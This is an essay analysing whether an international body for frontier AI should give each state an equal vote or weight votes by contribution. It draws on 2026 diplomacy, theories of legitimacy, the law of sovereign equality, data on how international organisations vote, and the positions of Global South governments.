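# Equal Votes or Votes by Contribution: The Legitimacy Dispute over Who Controls International AI Decisions

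## What is in dispute and what legitimacy means

International organisations divide votes among their members in different ways. In the United Nations General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, members that pay in more money have more votes. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build, chiefly in the United States and China. No international body has the power to limit how those companies train their systems. If states created one, they would have to decide who votes in it and how much each vote counts.

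One side wants each state to have one vote, based on sovereign equality, the principle of international law that states are legally equal whatever their size or power. The other side holds that those who pay for frontier AI, build it and carry its risks should control it, which points towards votes in proportion to what each member contributes, such as money or computing power. In a body of all UN members with equal votes, the United States and China would together hold 2 of 193 votes, about 1%. If votes were allocated by computing power, they would probably hold most of them, and the other 191 states could pass nothing that both opposed.

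### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds", the levels of ability at which states would want to act. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

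Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed the appeal at the start, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states had signed by November, by the count of the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds open, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and it also leaves the voting rule open.

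At a summit in the same week, the leaders of the two states that matter most, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. All of these items also concern other countries, which have no seat in the dialogue.

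November brought three more attempts, each with a different membership. In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on testing, accountability and early warning. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories, but not the United States or China. The signatories promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so they needed no common vote. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner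 Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to it.

The third attempt went to a vote in the Second Committee of the General Assembly, which handles economic and financial matters and gives every UN member one vote. The committee approved the draft resolution on AI governance over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia wrote the draft, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, reports 42 abstentions and says the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. On the EconoTimes figures, the draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, but only 43% when abstentions are counted. The full General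 Assembly was due to take it up in December.

The United States does not want a world AI agency, so these events are not a contest between a camp that wants equal votes and one that wants weighted votes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Trump's position that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. China's position is harder to place, since it talks to Washington behind closed doors but has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization open to others. For now, the practical alternative to an equal vote is often no vote at all, so a case for contribution-weighted votes has to persuade frontier states to join and everyone else to accept less than equality.

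### Principles, binding rules and joint projects

"International AI decisions" covers at least three kinds of thing, and a voting rule that suits one may be a poor fit for another.

States can agree on principles and commission scientific assessments. The Second Committee's draft and the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both fall into this category. A state that loses a vote on principles loses little because nobody can make it act on them, which is why large states tolerate equal votes in the General Assembly. For the same reason, the Assembly's majorities have little power, and 79 states can affirm the UN's role in AI without changing anything that happens in a data centre. Scientific findings depend on who chooses the scientists and which conditions they study, since neither the number of states in favour nor their share of the world's chips affects whether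 a model behaves dangerously. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a panel member, pointed out around the time of the Bridgetown summit that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, which a panel from two or three rich countries could easily have missed.

Voting power is hardest to settle for binding safety rules, such as a ceiling on training runs, compulsory testing before release, or inspections with a right of entry. Some of these rules need no voting system because no state would oppose them. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September starting with narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The dispute arises over rules that only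 some states want. A frontier state that loses the vote has to restrain its most valuable industry. A small state that loses remains exposed to a danger it did not create, often with little means of coping. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The frontier state can also make the rule fail by leaving or ignoring it, whereas a small state's departure has little effect. Equal votes therefore risk producing rules that the states building frontier AI disregard, while weighting votes by contribution risks letting those states write rules to suit themselves.

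A jointly funded AI project is the third kind. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors (the chips on which AI runs) that countries would share, and Guterres wants a fund for building AI capacity with about three billion dollars in initial pledges. Members of such a project decide on its budget, sites and access. Votes by contribution seem much more natural here than for a safety rule, because contributors can withhold their money and outsiders lose little if the project goes badly. This holds only while the project stays harmless to outsiders. If a group of states pooled its money to train a frontier model, non-members would also bear the risks, and the decision whether to proceed would closely resemble a binding safety rule. One organisation might then sensibly use one voting rule for its budget and another for safety.

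The institution in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal fits more than one of these categories. Convening states after a model crosses a threshold is close to what a discussion forum does. Setting and verifying standards could amount to regulation, depending on whether states must comply. Governments that argue over votes in such a body before settling its powers may well have different kinds of institution in mind.

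### The right to rule, and the belief in it

Both sides say that their rule would be the legitimate one, but people often confuse two meanings of the word. An institution has *normative* legitimacy if it has the right to rule, that is, to make decisions that others have good reason to comply with. It has *sociological* legitimacy if people and governments believe that it has that right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane drew the distinction in these terms in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution can have either kind without the other. Governments may defer for decades to a body that treats them unfairly, out of habit or dependence, and they may refuse to recognise one that treats them well.

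Normative and sociological legitimacy also call for different evidence. When Guterres claimed in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it alone represents the whole world, he was making a normative claim, which can only be tested by argument. In the same conversation he mentioned that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is modest evidence of sociological legitimacy, since it shows that governments will come to a UN forum but not whether they would obey one. The Second Committee vote points the other way. EconoTimes reports that it exposed divisions over the UN's role in AI discussions, and more countries voted no or abstained than voted yes.

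Political scientists usually trace a right to rule to two sources, which the German scholar Fritz Scharpf distinguished in *Governing in Europe* (1999). He was trying to explain why citizens should accept European Union decisions that their own parliaments had not made. *Input legitimacy* comes from how a decision is made and who takes part, which Scharpf calls government by the people. *Output legitimacy* comes from how well the decision solves the problem for those it governs, which he calls government for the people.

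Scharpf also thought that input and output legitimacy rest on different foundations. Majority voting gives a losing minority a reason to comply only if its members trust the majority not to exploit them, and that trust usually depends on a strong common identity. Output legitimacy requires only enough lasting common interests to make a shared institution worth having. If Europeans barely met the more demanding condition, 193 states plainly do not, which suggests that equal votes alone cannot make a global AI body legitimate. Scharpf's "people" were citizens, whereas the voters in an international body are governments. An equal vote therefore gives Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, the same weight as China, with 1.4 billion, and a large majority of states can represent a small minority of the world's people.

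Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, later added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on whether the process between input and output is competent, transparent, accountable and open to outsiders. She argues that a good process cannot make up for missing participation or bad results, but a corrupt or secretive one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

One decision of November 2026 shows how much the scores can differ. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, however much AI contributes to the planning (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If both governments keep to this, the agreement's output legitimacy would be high, because people everywhere would be safer, including the great majority who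 live in neither country. Its input legitimacy is very low outside the two countries, because two leaders settled a matter of life and death for everyone else. The process was also poor. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so outsiders have no text to hold either government to.

Supporters of an equal vote and supporters of control by contributors both make arguments about input and output, so the dispute is not a choice between fairness and effectiveness. Guterres made an input argument when he said, in EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. But people on his side also claim that rules work better when the states that have to apply them helped to write them, and that rule-makers who hear from few countries overlook harms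 in the rest. Supporters of control by contributors make the familiar output argument that a rule is worthless if the states with the data centres reject it. They also argue, on input, that those who bear the burden of a decision have a special right to take part in it, and that a government accountable to its voters should not have to yield to a majority that includes governments accountable to none.

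Much of the disagreement is about whom a decision on frontier AI governs, because both of Scharpf's tests depend on the answer. If the governed are the companies that must obey a training limit and the states in which they operate, then a handful of governments can both take part in the decision and judge its results. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, defines the governed much more broadly. When asked in Bridgetown, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She also said that small states often get no chance to share their view of the rules that affect them. On her account, Barbados is among the governed although it trains no frontier models, and a safety rule that protects only the countries with data centres would fail both tests.

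## What sovereign equality requires in law

Mottley's claim that small states should share in making the rules that affect them draws on sovereign equality, a principle more than 250 years old. Legal equality does not automatically entitle states to equal votes inside an organisation, and the legal texts support equal votes less than advocates often assume.

### From Vattel to The Hague

The Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel gave the principle of sovereign equality its classic form in *The Law of Nations* (1758), a handbook that governments and courts used for generations. He argued that people are naturally equal, and that nations are too, because they consist of people and, like people without a government, live under no common superior. A nation's strength therefore makes no difference to its rights. A dwarf is as much a man as a giant, he wrote, and "a small republic is no less a sovereign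 state than the most powerful kingdom".

Vattel knew of no organisation that could outvote a state, so he did not discuss voting rules. In assemblies, he expected a small state to yield to a large one if one of them had to go first, but he considered this deference ceremonial and thought it left their equality intact.

Courts drew a more important consequence from equality, which is that no nation can rightfully impose a rule on another. In *The Antelope* (1825), a case about Africans aboard a captured slave ship, US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights" and concluded that the slave trade remained lawful for any state that had not given it up. Equality here protected states that were doing harm from states that wanted to stop them. In AI governance, the same principle protects the United States and China from a majority of small states as much as it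 protects small states from them.

The first serious test of sovereign equality inside an institution was at the Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907, which 44 states attended. The United States, Germany and Britain wanted a standing world court with 17 judges, too few for every state to have a judge on the bench at once. Under their plan, eight great powers would each have had a judge sitting for the full twelve-year term, while every other state could appoint a judge for only part of it.

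Ruy Barbosa, the Brazilian delegate, led the opposition. The plan's defenders said it respected equality because every state had the same right to appoint a judge and only the exercise of that right differed. Barbosa answered that a right is not equal if one state exercises it for twelve years and another for a fraction of that time. He also disputed the ranking of states, complaining that the plan for a parallel court on captured merchant ships placed Brazil below European countries with smaller merchant fleets. He proposed instead that each state appoint a judge and that the judges take turns sitting in groups.

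The great powers would not accept a court on which they might have no judge, and Barbosa's allies rejected permanent seats for only eight states. The conference approved the rest of the draft and recommended that states bring it into force once they had agreed how to choose the judges, which they never did. A standing court had to wait until the 1920s, when the League of Nations, instead of allotting seats, had its Council and Assembly elect the judges separately. The great powers were strong in the Council, while every member had one vote in the Assembly, and a candidate had to win in both. Small states could thus block an arrangement that offended their equality, but they went more than a decade without the court that most of them wanted.

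### The Charter and the declarations of the 1970s

The phrase "sovereign equality" entered diplomacy in the Moscow Declaration of 1943, in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China promised a new world organisation. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter (1945) then made it the principle on which the organisation is based. The committee that drafted the article at San Francisco listed four elements of the term, none of which is a right to an equal vote: states are legally equal, they enjoy the rights inherent in full sovereignty, other states must respect their personality, territory and independence, and they must carry out their international duties.

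The right to an equal vote in the General Assembly comes from Article 18 of the UN Charter, which gives each member one vote. If sovereign equality already guaranteed equal votes, the drafters would not have needed Article 18, and the veto that Article 27 gives the five permanent members of the Security Council would contradict the Charter's first principle. Australia and other smaller powers opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference but signed the Charter even though they lost.

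In 1970 the General Assembly adopted a fuller statement, the Friendly Relations Declaration, without a vote. It affirms that states have equal rights and duties "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature". Its list of elements expands the one from San Francisco and adds each state's right to choose its own political, social, economic and cultural system. Like the earlier list, it does not mention voting. The omission has some legal significance because the International Court of Justice has since treated parts of the Declaration as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

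Supporters of an equal vote have a better text in the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1974 during developing countries' campaign for a new economic order. Under Article 10, all states are juridically equal and have "the right to participate fully and effectively in the international decision-making process" on world economic, financial and monetary problems. They are to do so through the appropriate international organisations, "in accordance with their existing and evolving rules".

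The second phrase limits much of what the first one grants. In 1974 the International Monetary Fund's existing rules already tied votes to members' financial quotas, and Article 10 left those rules in place. The Assembly's declaration on the new economic order, adopted that May, went further and asked for participation "on the basis of equality of all countries". Still, the word "evolving" in Article 10 implies that members may have to revise old rules, and "effectively" is hard to reconcile with a vote too small ever to change a result. Article 10 therefore supports a claim to more than a token share of votes but does not establish a claim to an equal share.

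The 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States has weaker legal force than the 1970 Declaration. It was adopted by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions, and the states that opposed it or abstained included the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and France, which together held a large part of the world economy. Like other General Assembly recommendations, the Charter can help to show that a customary rule exists, but that is difficult when the states whose behaviour the rule would change have refused to accept it. Article 10 concerns economic problems, so anyone who wants to extend it to AI must also argue by analogy.

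### Equal capacity and equal votes

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen examined the Moscow phrase in *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944). He noted that states do not have the same rights and duties. A coastal state, for example, has duties towards foreign ships that a landlocked state cannot have. He concluded that equality must mean an equal capacity for rights and duties, so that states in the same circumstances are subject to the same rules. Kelsen thought this required little more than that officials apply the law as it stands, which they can do even when the law treats states very differently.

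International lawyers often argued that because states are equal, none can be bound without its consent. Kelsen pointed out that a state can consent in advance by joining a treaty that sets up a body with the power to decide by majority. A state that later loses a vote is bound because it accepted the treaty. On this reasoning, neither sovereignty nor equality rules out majority voting or a body on which only some members sit.

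So thin a notion of equality would permit a treaty that gave one member all the votes. Legal scholar Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) offers a richer account that divides sovereign equality into three kinds. *Formal equality* is equality before a court. If Barbados brings a claim against China, the judges must treat the two alike. *Legislative equality* concerns lawmaking, and includes a state's right not to be bound by rules it has not accepted and its claim to equal votes and representation where states make rules together. *Existential equality* is a state's right to exist and to choose its own form of government.

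Demanding one vote per state in an AI body means demanding legislative equality. Simpson finds that formal equality has survived fairly well, but that the great powers have repeatedly obtained special legal rights since 1815, which he calls "legalised hegemony". His history shows that unequal rule-making is normal, though that does not make it right. An advocate of equal votes can accept this history and reply that the principle has been violated for two centuries. That reply is a respectable moral argument but a weaker legal one, because international law comes largely from what states do and accept.

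Kelsen and Simpson would agree that sovereign equality settles two basic points. Every state has full legal personality and can make treaties, bring claims and control its territory on the same terms as any other. A treaty also cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A club of frontier states that voted by computing power could not order Barbados to admit inspectors, and the General Assembly could not oblige the United States to cap training runs.

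Sovereign equality does not require any particular voting rule within an international organisation. Traditionally it meant unanimity, which the League of Nations required for most decisions and which gives each member a veto. Majority voting departs from that tradition even when votes are equal, because an outvoted state must comply with a rule it opposed. Majority voting with equal votes and voting weighted by contribution therefore need the same legal basis, a treaty in which members agree that they can be outvoted.

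How an AI body is founded can affect how its votes are allocated. If the General Assembly created it as a subsidiary organ, which Article 22 of the Charter allows, the body would normally vote as the Assembly does and, like the Assembly, could do little more than make recommendations. A body with binding powers over AI companies would almost certainly need a new treaty, and its members would have to negotiate the voting rules from scratch.

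### How 266 organisations vote

State practice supports the same conclusion. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005. They started from a standard list of organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings of all members. They searched treaties, constitutions and legal compendia for the original rules and found them for 80% of the 334 organisations that qualified. Where an organisation had several bodies or rules, they recorded the rule for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest body. They classed a rule as unanimity if each member could veto, as majoritarian if votes were equal and no single member could block, and as weighted if some members had more voting power than others.

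Majority voting was the most common system in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), at about 45%, followed by unanimity at about 35% and weighted voting at about 20%. These percentages are best read as approximate, because Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes the overview as a rough note that relies partly on language models.

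Both sides can use these numbers. About four organisations in five distribute votes equally, since unanimity also gives each member one vote. But in the 35% that require unanimity, members accepted equality along with a veto, and only 45% adopted the rule that would let a majority of small states bind the large ones. These shares also imply that founders chose unequal votes for about fifty organisations, which would be a remarkable number of breaches if weighted voting violated a basic principle of law.

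Developing countries were among those founders. When African governments set up the African Development Bank in 1963, with no rich country as a member, they gave larger shareholders more votes. Forethought also notes that some developing countries kept supporting weighted voting in development banks and commodity agreements during the 1960s and 1970s, while developing countries as a group were campaigning against it elsewhere.

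An organisation's function predicts its voting rule fairly well. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a commodity organisation, such as a producers' cartel, raises it by 30. Work on international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. Size also matters. Once an ordinary organisation has more than 40 founding members, the predicted probability of majority voting is above 90%. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability of weighted voting by 8 points.

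These patterns suggest conflicting voting rules for a global AI regulator, which would deal with security, have a very large membership and be useless without two major powers. The count covers only the rules that organisations started with, and it gives a fisheries commission of five states the same weight as a worldwide body. Half of the organisations had fewer than ten founders. Many also decide by consensus in practice, although governments negotiating a consensus usually know who would win a vote.

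### Consent and what it costs to refuse

Defenders of weighted votes can use Kelsen's argument to answer the charge of inequality by saying that a state with few votes agreed to have few. The Permanent Court of International Justice made the general point in its first judgment, the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, holding that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". On this view, a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a small vote.

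That case shows how little may be needed for a state's consent to count. Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions through the Kiel Canal, and the court held it to its promise of free passage. Germany had made that promise in the Treaty of Versailles, which it signed in 1919 under the threat of renewed war.

The law has since become somewhat stricter. The Vienna Convention of 1969 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. A group of developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that this would put many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure without voiding the treaties it produces. A government that signs because staying out would do it too much harm has therefore legally consented.

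The founding of the World Trade Organization in 1995 is an example of this. Some members of the older trade agreement, the GATT, disliked the new commitments that the major economies proposed. The major economies decided to leave the GATT and sign a new treaty, so that anyone who wanted to keep trading with them on the old terms also had to accept the new ones. According to an account quoted by Forethought, some members called this coercive but "had little choice but to capitulate".

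The WTO gives each member one vote and normally decides by consensus. Although its members were always legally equal, they faced pressure before any vote, when they had to choose between joining and losing access to their largest markets. An equal vote therefore does not prove that members consented freely. It does protect them after they join, because they can resist the next set of commitments from inside, which a member with a very small weighted vote could hardly do.

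A government's signature on a treaty is better evidence that the voting rule is fair when the government could have refused without much loss. A government that declines to join a development bank keeps everything it had before, so if it joins with 1% of the votes, it presumably thinks the loans are worth it. GATT members that refused the WTO treaty would have lost trade rights they already had. A country that stayed outside an AI safety body would keep its formal freedom, but it would be exposed to a dangerous model whether it joined or not, and frontier states might one day make access to chips or advanced models conditional on membership. Its government could reasonably sign almost any treaty that reduced the danger a little, so its signature would make the voting rule lawful but would be weak evidence that the rule was fair.

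Many governments also never took part in the original bargain. Only four of the UN's 51 original members were African, because most of the continent was still under colonial rule. States that became independent later could accept the existing organisations as they stood or stay outside. If the frontier states and their allies founded an AI body now and opened it to others later, they would repeat this sequence.

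Some states can refuse unequal rules much more easily than others, which helps to explain why such rules survive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to forgo them. India called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined, but most smaller states accepted it. Blake and Payton expect weighted votes where an organisation needs particular states, because those states can credibly threaten to stay out. The United States, for example, declined to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor. Weaker states have some protection if they can leave later. Treaties with majority or weighted voting appear to contain exit clauses more often than treaties with unanimity, which suggests that states expecting to lose votes bargain for the right to leave.

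### One vote each, for members that pay

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, and Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for budgetary questions. This is one of the few matters on which a majority of equal votes can bind the largest states. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) gives the American share of the $3.45 billion regular budget as 22% and the Chinese share as 20%, so the two states are together liable for 42% of the budget and have two votes on it.

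Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years, although the Assembly may let it vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. The rule makes payment a condition of voting but does not weight votes by contribution, so a state that pays a thousand times more than another still has one vote.

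The penalty has fallen mainly on poor countries. AP's *UN chief says 9 African nations, Iran in arrears on UN dues* (2021) lists ten members that were due to lose their vote. The minimum payment to keep it was $16.25 million for Iran, $22,804 for South Sudan and $6,733 for Niger. Four members were over the arrears limit in June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025).

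The United States is the largest debtor, and it still has its vote. In September 2026 it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, and a UN spokesman said it was no longer at risk of losing its vote under Article 19 for 2027. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, it still owed about $4.26 billion at the end of that month, made up of $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. The threshold is relative to a member's dues, so a large contributor can owe billions and remain below it.

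Washington's debt is partly deliberate. According to Reuters, a US official said in August that payments would depend on continued UN reform. In October, India's delegate objected to this approach without naming the United States, telling the Assembly's budget committee that "full, timely and unconditional payment" is a Charter obligation. Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) adds that, by India's account, a single member owed more than 90% of the arrears to the regular budget. Withholding money gives the United States influence over the UN that its one vote does not.

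The Assembly has never enforced Article 19 against a great power. In 1964 the Soviet Union passed the arrears threshold after refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations that it considered illegal, and France was about to follow. The United States demanded that they lose their votes. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went through almost its entire session without formally voting. In August 1965 the United States dropped the demand, while reserving the right to withhold payments itself.

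Even strict enforcement of Article 19 would hurt the United States less than it hurts Niger. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, Eugene Chen, writing as casquebleu (2025), forecast that the United States would cross the threshold in 2027 or 2028, but the September payment has removed the risk for 2027. Chen also pointed out that Article 19 applies only to the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council whatever it owed.

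## The argument for an equal vote

Sovereign equality does not settle how a new AI body should vote, so governments that want equal votes there need other arguments. They had a chance to make them in September 2026, in their annual speeches to the UN General Assembly. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

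### What governments asked for in September 2026

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. In the remarks it quotes, no government demands one state, one vote. Mottley came closest when she said that a technology affecting every state needs rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". That opportunity could be a vote on the rules, a place in the negotiations or an invitation to comment on a draft.

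In the General Assembly, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its proposed fund for building AI capacity. She pointed out that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines. In the Security Council, Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner said that developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or receive standards they had too little part in shaping (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)).

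South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules on AI, and he tied this to the continent's reserves of critical minerals. In Molobela (2026), *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, the country's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, asked for a global framework and noted that AI companies themselves had called for slower development. Congo and South Africa are partly arguing from contribution, since they want influence in return for minerals the industry needs. A formula that counted cobalt as well as chips would give Congo a much larger share than its 1 vote in 193.

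Pakistan was more suspicious of the safety agenda. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that in November another Pakistani envoy asked the Council to let all member states take part in developing such technologies, a request that goes well beyond a say in the rules.

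Other governments in the Global South want less AI regulation, or want to regulate it at home. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to build its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance, and objected that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took nearly the opposite view, accusing a handful of technology companies of running a race without ethical limits while bypassing the UN, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

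These governments have different interests in a majority vote. Nigeria and Argentina might well use their votes in a global regulator to weaken it. India has little reason to want a body in which other states could outvote it on decisions about its own models. So an equal vote would not automatically produce the strict safety rules that Barbados wants, and Global South governments would first have to agree on what to vote for.

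### A vote, a seat and access to the technology

A vote lets a state change the result of a decision. A seat lets it hear what others plan, object, and bargain. Access means chips, models, training and money. A state may have one of these without the others, though speeches at the UN tend not to distinguish them.

The Global Dialogue is meant to give every country, large and small, "a voice" in shaping AI, according to a president of the General Assembly (United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Its July 2026 meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. The United States wants even such talks to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

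A seat can also carry more than an equal share of power. In the speech where he asked for an African role in AI rules, Lamola demanded permanent African seats on the Security Council "with all the prerogatives" of the present permanent members, according to ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026). Those prerogatives include the veto. Pakistan rejects new permanent seats. In May, Dar said that reform "must not enlarge privilege" and proposed more elected seats, shared among the regions (DNA News Agency's *Ishaq Dar* (2026)). Neither was talking about an AI body, but the two countries would probably disagree about one in the same way. If frontier states offered Africa a permanent place on a small governing board, South Africa might accept a position that Pakistan considers a breach of equality.

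For many poor countries, access may matter most. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Sebastian Bastian, a minister from the Bahamas, wanted small island states included from the start, but warned that access means little without the capacity to use the technology and keep it running (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)).

Frontier states can exploit the difference between access and decision-making power, because they give up less by granting access than by sharing power. A government that mainly wants computing power for its hospitals might reasonably trade its claim to a vote for a guaranteed supply, but the supplier can end such a bargain. This is Dar's worry about gatekeeping, and a vote on the conditions of supply would be some protection.

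### The BRICS statement and the 118 states

The BRICS states, a bloc of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had set out a common position ten months before Dar's speech to the Council in May. Their *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, called for AI governance that is centred on the UN, represents all countries, and respects national sovereignty and national law. The leaders also defended every country's right to develop and use AI, and asked for help in building capacity.

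The BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre, but they did not ask for equal votes. The UN has several voting rules, and in the Security Council Russia and China have vetoes that they lack in the General Assembly. Respect for national law would also leave each government free to ignore the majority. The statement is good evidence that large developing countries dislike rules made by groups of Western countries, but weak evidence that they would accept rules made by a majority of the UN's 193 members.

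The best-known evidence of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts whom Guterres appointed. The report covers seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of the initiatives, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

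The contrast between the seven countries that joined every initiative and the 118 that joined none slightly exaggerates the imbalance. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have joined them all. Most of the initiatives produced non-binding principles, so countries outside them lost influence over the wording but gained no new duties. Still, the 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's members, and they had no part in documents whose definitions are likely to be reused in later rules.

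The UN has since given all of them a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which drew the 111 newcomers that Guterres mentioned. But the advisory body counted only initiatives outside the UN, which have changed less. Some Global South governments signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, while the Paris declaration and the US-Chinese talks on AI incidents began without most of them.

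### Those affected should have a say

Mottley's claim that rules for a technology affecting every state need every state's input has a philosophical counterpart in the *all-affected principle*. The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the principle its most discussed defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that people must settle who the voters are before they can vote on anything, and they cannot settle this by a vote without already knowing who may take part. His answer is that the voters should be the people whose interests the decision affects. National borders roughly approximate this group, because people who live in the same territory usually affect one another.

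The obvious reading of the principle, that a decision belongs to those it actually affects, is circular, because who is affected depends on the result of the vote, and the result depends on who votes. Suppose a few frontier states vote on whether a company may release a model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. If they refuse, the banks of Barbados are unaffected, and Barbadians had no claim to a vote. If they agree and criminals use it to empty those banks, Barbadians should have had one.

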